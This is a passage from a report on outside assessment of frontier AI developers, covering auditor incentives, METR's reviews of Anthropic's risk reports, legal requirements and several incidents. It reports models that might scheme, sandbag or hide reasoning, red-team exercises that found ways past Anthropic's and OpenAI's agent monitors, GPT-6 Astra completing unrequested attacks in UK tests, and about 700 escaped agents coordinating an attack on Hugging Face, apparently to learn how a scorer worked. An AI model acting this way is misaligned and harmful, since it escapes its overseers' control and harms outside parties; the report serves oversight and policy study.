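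An assessor that refuses payment, as METR does, still needs access to developers' models. METR uses the free access it gets for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that took offence at a report could disrupt all three by withdrawing it. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, listed free access among its conflicting incentives in an undated post (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*).

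By late September 2026, METR had listed 22 assessments on its website, 19 of which it carried out in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR can assess a leading American model in depth only if its developer agrees, and METR knows this even if no developer threatens to withhold access.

Social closeness probably matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and enjoy the Friday drinks find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become their friends. An assessor who knows and likes the engineer responsible for a gap in the monitoring records may assume it was an oversight instead of investigating it.

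### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on these incentives comes from environmental auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

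This system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified the auditors and reviewed their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. Even so, the regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants outside the reformed system paid about 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

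The researchers randomly placed about half of the 473 plants in a reformed system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
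- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, often just below it. The reforms reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The researchers also measured emissions about six months after the last audits and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

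Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that these same firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms. This is probably the experiment's most important result for AI, because it suggests that an assessor's good character isn't enough protection when the incentives are bad.

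Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks.

### How much of this carries over to AI

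The back-checks worked because pollution has an agreed measure. Two teams that sample the same outlet with the same equipment, typically ten days apart, should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way. A second assessor can rerun a benchmark, repeat an attack on the safeguards, or check whether a monitor was on during a particular week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

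If two assessors disagree about whether the risk from a model is "very low", nobody can take a second measurement to find out which of them is right. Bonuses for accuracy would also create a bad incentive, because an assessor who earned more by matching a second assessor's conclusion would have a reason to guess what that conclusion will be.

Assigning assessors at random is also harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the study, whereas only METR has Anthropic's highest level of access. If only three or four groups were qualified, a developer could guess fairly well which one would be assigned.

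The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up most. A developer that gets an honest and unfavourable report may have little more than its reputation to lose. Copying the reforms could therefore make reports on AI more accurate without making the models much safer.

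Even without an agreed measure of risk, a fee that can't cover the work is a warning sign, and some AI tests are expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who wanted to test whether models can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any testing began. An assessor without that money will probably use published flaws, which the model may have seen in training.

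### What financial auditing changed after Enron

Outside auditors have checked company accounts for much longer than they have assessed AI systems, and one of their failures seems relevant here. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in the early 2000s, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning millions in consulting fees from it. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

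In 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts the other services auditors can sell to companies they audit. It also placed the auditors of public companies under a non-profit oversight body that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues, who recount this history, wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

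They also cite two studies of credit rating agencies, which have a similar conflict of interest. The first compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The second study found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team. An AI assessor could apply this by separating the staff who negotiate access and funding from those who decide what the evidence means.

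The United States has no national body that oversees AI assessors as one oversees accountants. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House Accord provides for outside auditors without defining who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins and to accept independent review of their own quality. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from more demand for it, but the accord does have the gap she describes.

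### Who does the work in 2026, and who pays for it

The sector is still small, although its funding has started to grow quickly. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME, and fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

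METR's donors include foundations, pooled charitable funds, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR has apparently tightened this rule since Barnes's post, which describes METR as open to such donations as long as they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

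Staff are harder to find than money. elizabethbarnes explains that METR needs people who might otherwise work at the developers, so it has to compete with what those companies pay. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. An organisation of fewer than 50 people can't provide those experts for companies that employ thousands.

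Vals AI, a for-profit company, builds benchmarks that measure how well models do the tasks of particular industries. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million that August. Investment makes an evaluator less dependent on any one customer at first, but the investors will eventually expect a return. If developers turn out to be the main buyers of evaluations, a for-profit evaluator will have commercial reasons to stay on friendly terms with them.

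Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays for its evaluators and the two companies also do other business together. A harsh report could cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. Andersen was in a similar position at Enron, although there is no evidence that Accenture has softened a finding. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, when it announced the payment, said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic said it was paying anyway because the work is important and urgent.

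### The proposed remedies

If developers paid into a common fund under a fixed formula and someone else hired the assessors, no single company could reward a favourable report or punish a critical one by changing the fee. But if contributions were voluntary, developers could still cut them together when they disliked the results. The Gujarat experiment didn't test whether an industry would keep paying for audits that embarrass it, because the researchers raised the money themselves. A fund also can't give assessors access, as METR's position shows.

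If a third party assigned the assessors, developers could no longer shop for a lenient one. But there are few assessors to choose from, and they specialise. A group that is good at assessing biological risk may be no use for checking monitors, so whoever makes the assignments has to understand the work. Developers could also reasonably object to giving their most sensitive information to an organisation whose security they hadn't been able to check.

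Accreditation has the most political support. In June 2025 the policy non-profit Fathom proposed that governments license "independent verification organizations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, includes a provision for such bodies, and OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports the provision. California is also setting up a state register of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

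That seems right, but a licence doesn't remove an assessor's dependence on the company. Gujarat's auditors all had certificates, and plants could still choose the lenient ones. If developers can pick from a list of licensed verifiers, the verifiers' independence will depend largely on whether the licensing body repeats some of their work and revokes the licences of those who work badly. Desai, who favours accreditation, also warns that an assurance process could become too expensive for smaller developers to take part in.

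Rotation requires an assessor to hand over to another after a fixed period, before its relationship with the company becomes too comfortable. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, perhaps because the next auditor would have wanted the plant's business just as much. In AI, rotation would also waste knowledge. METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a new organisation would have to spend some of its time learning what METR's staff already know. Rotating individual staff within an assessor would lose less of this knowledge, but the organisation would still depend on the developer.

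Cooling-off periods would stop people from assessing a company they recently left or joining one they recently assessed. The argument for them is strongest where former employees still own shares they can't yet sell. But most of the people who best understand how frontier models work learned it at frontier developers. Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and was running the project that tested GPT-4 less than a year later, so even a one-year rule would have kept her out of that work. Former employees aren't always sympathetic to the company they left, either. Barnes told TIME she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees.

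Public assessors, such as the British and American government institutes, don't need a developer's fees, but they have reasons to be lenient if their government wants the industry to grow. CNBC reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and did not want to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. An institute that answers to such a government could find it hard to call a leading American model unsafe. Unless the law gives it a right of access, a public assessor also needs the developer's permission, as METR does.

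### Whether working inside leads to capture

None of these remedies does much to stop auditors from becoming friends with the people they assess. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own experiment is some evidence against this, since the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But Gujarat's auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, far less contact than an auditor would have while working in a developer's office for months.

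The main reply is that an assessor who keeps its distance from a company learns less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that its study of AI agents inside four companies involved access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. An assessor with an ordinary customer account could not have studied those models. In a November 2026 post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise wrote that reviewers can form a clearer picture when they have more access.

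McCandlish has an interest in defending his company's arrangement, but Chiodo, one of its sharper critics, agrees with much of the premise. He told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they primarily need access to people. Assessors probably can't get to know a company's staff well enough to learn from them without some risk of coming to like them.

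METR's November report from inside Anthropic gives an early indication of whether an assessor can stay independent. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It published this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and less than two months after the company's chief executive had called for a slower pace. An assessor that had lost its independence would probably have softened the conclusion. However, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so a finding that Anthropic strongly disputes would be a better test.

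Assessors could also lower the risk themselves by sending people into the company for fixed terms and having colleagues outside it interpret the evidence. The outside group could pick records at random and ask for the originals, much as the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. This would take additional qualified people, and confidentiality rules would have to let the outside group see what their colleagues saw.

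## What outside assessors found when they checked developers' conclusions

Outside assessors have mostly agreed with developers that the model under review was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they have been less satisfied with the developers' evidence. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about risk, which makes the conclusions of these two organizations the easiest to compare.

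### Two reports on sabotage

In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic considered nine ways sabotage by a model could lead to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code, corrupt its successors' training data, or copy itself out of the company and operate alone. Anthropic argued that three general factors reduced the risk from all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across interactions.

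METR agreed that each of the nine routes contributed little risk and that Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks. It only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and stable goals. It argued that a model with a simple bad aim might pursue it by something like instinct, without writing down anything incriminating, so the absence of incriminating reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR still thought such behavior unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited, a reason that becomes less convincing as models become more capable.

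Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether a scheming model would gain from pretending to be weak. Anthropic had argued that it rarely would, since people give an unreliable model less work and so fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that the model might do it to mislead researchers about the longer-term trend while waiting for a better opportunity.

METR's review led Anthropic to improve its report before publishing it. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. METR found no problem serious enough to make it reject the report's main conclusion.

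METR based some of its agreement on private evidence. It read a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on, but it couldn't publish the answers. METR judged Anthropic's redactions small and justified, but it needed redacted information to agree that the conclusion also covered Opus 4.1, so readers have to trust METR on that point.

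In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main doubt was about Anthropic's alignment tests, because the model might have behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more that they missed.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence about the model, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release Opus 4.6. METR's agreement in March therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence at the time.

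### The staff survey on automated research

The same problem was more serious in METR's next review, published in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR accepted this conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

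Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that matters more in a small sample.

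METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. This evidence also came after the model's release.

Anthropic then revised the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* no longer criticized how Anthropic presented the evidence, but still objected to part of the reasoning, because Anthropic had focused on whether a model could take over research completely and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed research up substantially long before that. By the autumn, the possibility of such a speedup had become the main question.

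### What Anthropic concluded in August

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, ran to 186 pages and covered February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but was noticeably less sure of this, because its models now scored close to the maximum on its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products. Anthropic still estimated that its research had sped up less than twofold.

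A factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
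- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Two METR reviews dealt with different parts of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light check that relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. A check like this can test whether an argument is coherent, but not whether the underlying records support it. For its review of the section on automated research, METR had eleven weeks of access to internal data.

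In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

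### How METR measured the acceleration

METR had much more information than the public did. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of sources, which includes scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's methods, staff numbers, computing power used in training, code output and internal surveys. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring AI's effect on research met METR's team frequently. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

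The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of AI progress from the research group Epoch AI. Such an index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models from different years even when no single benchmark suits them all. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three of the models METR included were unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

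METR also considered private evidence, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Because that range includes values above and below the threshold of two, METR could reasonably call it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but it couldn't be certain.

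### Why the estimates differ

Anthropic gave lower figures than METR in the system cards for two recent models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included data from newer, unreleased models.

| Source of the estimate | Basis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public August report | Company's own judgement | Less than 2 |
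| Opus 5.5 system card | Company's own estimate | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Company's own estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR, using AECI | Benchmark scores, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, using Anthropic's private figures | Figures behind the August claim | 1.97 |
| METR's overall judgement | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
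| Toby Ord | The same scores, allowing for a one-off jump | About 1.4 |

Rodriguez gives the figure of 1.97 in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves). That figure is consistent with the central estimate of just under two in the private version of Anthropic's report.

Ord, a philosopher, has perhaps the best objection to METR's benchmark result. Rodriguez reports Ord's argument that Mythos, one of the models in the series, came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. If the jump is counted separately, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. thezvi thinks a single jump at Mythos could explain the public models' scores, but not once the newer internal models are included. Even so, it is hard to tell a jump from a faster trend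 with only a handful of recent models.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part Anthropic had left unredacted. He may be right, and METR said the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. If he is, Ord can't examine the evidence that best answers him.

There are other reasons for doubt. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with those of other companies, which could mean it was catching up. AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. And the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. This also affects the threshold, because Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained earlier rate. If Anthropic had once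 sustained a faster pace than it did between March 2024 and October 2025, the relevant ratio would be lower than METR's.

However, METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. METR also noted that AECI may sometimes understate practical progress.

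### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that using AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae reports that METR considered this number very uncertain. If the 80% applies to the extra 0.9 in the benchmark estimate, progress without AI would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

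The public evidence for that share is fairly thin. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and researchers told METR that AI had sped up their work a great deal. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought these could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR accepted that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but thought that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, mainly by assisting researchers rather than doing research alone.

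Some staff estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, calculated how large the effect on researchers would have to be to double the rate of progress in capabilities. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. Researchers call the product of the two effective compute, and its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If methods used to contribute a growth rate of m and compute contributed c, the total was m + c. To double the total while c stays the same, methods must contribute 2m + c, which is 2 + c/m times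 as much as before. If compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as methods, methods must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

She then assumes that discovering better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In the simple economic model she uses, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so speeding up discovery by a given factor requires increasing labour by the square of that factor. That gives 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Since the easiest ideas are found first, she thinks the current figure may be about 10 times.

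Cotra points out that this is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement adds little support to METR's finding, because her calculation assumes that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, and the number it matches comes from polls that METR considered very weak evidence.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had made an earlier estimate without access to Anthropic's internal data. He started from the company's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that each line of code was as useful as before. Others at METR disagreed. By Cotra's method, doubling researchers' output would make overall progress only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, so Kwa's minimum figure was compatible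 with Anthropic's claim in August. METR needed internal data to reach a more precise conclusion.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR's full report to Anthropic was about 100 pages long. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI and METR's analysis of what might slow progress. In the public version, METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

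The analysis of possible bottlenecks is probably the most valuable material that readers can't see. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas for better methods would stop further progress in the following 12 months. But it wasn't confident, because its understanding of those limits changed several times as it received more information. If outside experts had been able to read the analysis, someone who knew about the supply of training data, for example, might have noticed a mistake.

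Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat printed in full. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he called the redacted information commercially sensitive, and argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

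These reasons justify keeping the details from competitors, but not from everyone. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He also supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full text. A second group of experts working under confidentiality rules could check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to competitors.

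### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In August, Anthropic did not believe it had reached the threshold, but in early November it wrote in the registration document for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, writing the day after METR's report came out, thought Anthropic already had. Rodriguez then reported that, in a later version of the filing, Anthropic says it has crossed the threshold, based on its current speed and what it expects from its next models.

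METR's work may have contributed to this change, but the public record can't show how much. Newer models and more data than in August gave Anthropic other reasons to reconsider. According to McCandlish, the company also invited METR in because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

Anthropic had planned to have serious measures in place by this point to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. According to Rodriguez, the company had said only that it was evaluating the implications, not what it would do. McCandlish had promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood relative to its policy and new steps on safety and security. The filing covers where the company stood relative to its policy. The full analysis had apparently not appeared by the time of Rodriguez's account,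 since the company had announced no new steps by then.

### Attacking the companies' monitors

Reviews of written arguments can miss weaknesses that appear only when someone attacks a system. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring and security for its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported that they had also found several new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

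Both companies rely on monitoring as part of their argument that powerful agents are safe to use internally. The exercises don't show how often a model would find or exploit the same weaknesses, but when one or two people find several vulnerabilities in three weeks, there are probably more. OpenAI's own tests had already shown that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, so the developer and the outside assessors agreed that the monitors were fallible.

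### Two tests of Astra with different results

OpenAI's findings on how GPT-6 Astra behaves seem to contradict those of an outside assessor. In OpenAI's honeypot tests, Astra never tried to access the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. But on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Astra had completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs of a full simulation. The figure for Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

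OpenAI counted attempts, while the institute counted completed attacks, which also require skill. Astra could therefore be less inclined than Sol to misbehave and still do more damage. As an invented example, if Sol attempted the attack in 40% of runs and succeeded in a sixth of those attempts, it would complete the attack in about 7% of runs. If Astra attempted it in only 30% of runs but nearly always succeeded, it would complete it in almost 30%.

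But this can't explain everything, because Astra must have attempted the attack in at least 29.2% of the institute's runs. Its perfect record in OpenAI's tests did not carry over to a different situation, so a developer that relied on that record as evidence of good conduct in general would have been mistaken.

The institute's result also has limits, because 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the released product would attack a real company. The institute tested a version that was not final, and it had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which might have stopped some of the attacks. Astra may also have suspected that the targets were simulated, as other models did when researchers recreated an incident at the institute. Still, the result shows that OpenAI's safeguards had more to contain than its own tests of conduct suggested.

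### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 was an unplanned test of OpenAI's assumptions. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it found on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research all published reports, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report established who was responsible and when the company knew. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR examined what the agents had been doing and why. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages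 and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A developer could reduce theft by protecting the answers better, but agents would still have an incentive to investigate how they will be scored. An agent's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of its motives, so METR's explanation is less certain than its figures for messages and agents.

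OpenAI had paused some of its training and announced stricter controls before the reports came out. The attack, rather than METR's findings, seems to have prompted those changes. The investigation did add to what others knew, and on 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the incident and similar risks elsewhere in the industry.

### What changed after the checks

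| Case | Conclusion | Evidence | Company's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Unchanged; METR agreed | Anthropic fixed several problems before publication | No known change |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unchanged; METR agreed | METR identified weak claims and misbehaviour the tests had missed | No known change |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Unchanged; METR agreed for other reasons | Anthropic corrected the presentation; problems with the reasoning remained | No known change |
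| Automated research, November 2026 | METR agreed that risk was low but thought the threshold might already have been crossed; Anthropic later said it had crossed it | METR added new estimates, but Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence | Anthropic was evaluating the implications |
| Monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | No overall verdict | Testers found new vulnerabilities | No known change |
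| UK institute's tests of Astra, September 2026 | No known change to OpenAI's judgement | Astra's good conduct in OpenAI's tests did not carry over | No known change |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | The agents were not isolated, as OpenAI had intended | METR added the scale of the coordination and a likely motive | OpenAI had already paused some training |

These cases can't show how often developers are right, because developers chose most of what the assessors examined. All five of METR's reviews of risk reports concern Anthropic, which has been unusually willing to submit its arguments for review. METR's *Featured Research* lists even the Hugging Face investigation as a partnership.

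If companies mostly submit the claims they are surest of, assessors will agree with them more often than they would with claims chosen at random. At least once, though, Anthropic let METR examine a claim about automated research that Anthropic was becoming less sure of, and METR disagreed about the threshold. No one had planned beforehand to assess the Hugging Face attack, which exposed the most serious failure of the seven.

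Anthropic also disclosed in August that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months, and it revised its risk rating. METR's review of the February report covered only automated research, so it did not examine that classifier.

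## What the law requires developers to show

METR could examine Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed. Legislators in Europe, China and several American states have begun to require some testing and disclosure. Most of their laws make developers assess their own risks and follow their own safety plans, but let them decide how much risk is acceptable. No American state law on frontier models requires a developer to get government approval before a release.

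| Rule | What the developer has to show | To whom, and when | Who checks | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The system meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight | National authorities on request; the file must be complete before sale | Usually the provider itself, sometimes an approved testing body | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal from the market |
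| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | It has tested the model and reduced the most serious risks | The European Commission, by release if the developer follows the EU's code of practice | The developer, outside evaluators (with exceptions) and the Commission | Fines on the same scale; restriction or recall of the model |
| California SB 53 | It has a published safety framework, follows it and has assessed catastrophic risks | The public, by release; a state office for risks from internal use | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
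| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | State officials | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus an independent audit | The public before release; audits every year from 2028 | An outside auditor | At least some publicity, because the law has rules on publishing audit results |
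| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Nothing, unless Congress passes it | Not applicable | Independent verification organisations, under the bill | Not applicable |
| China's generative AI rules | The service has passed a security assessment | The internet regulator, before public release | The developer or an assessor it hires, then the regulator | No lawful public launch |
| White House Accord | Its internal controls work | A committee of its own board, with no set date | An internal team and an outside auditor | No legal penalty |

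### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI systems according to what people use them for. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and some police work. AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also count as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

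For most of the listed uses, providers do the assessment themselves. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants reviews its own technical file and quality controls, signs a declaration that the software complies, and registers it in an EU database. No outsider has to look at the file unless an authority asks for it. If the company later changes the software substantially, it has to repeat the assessment.

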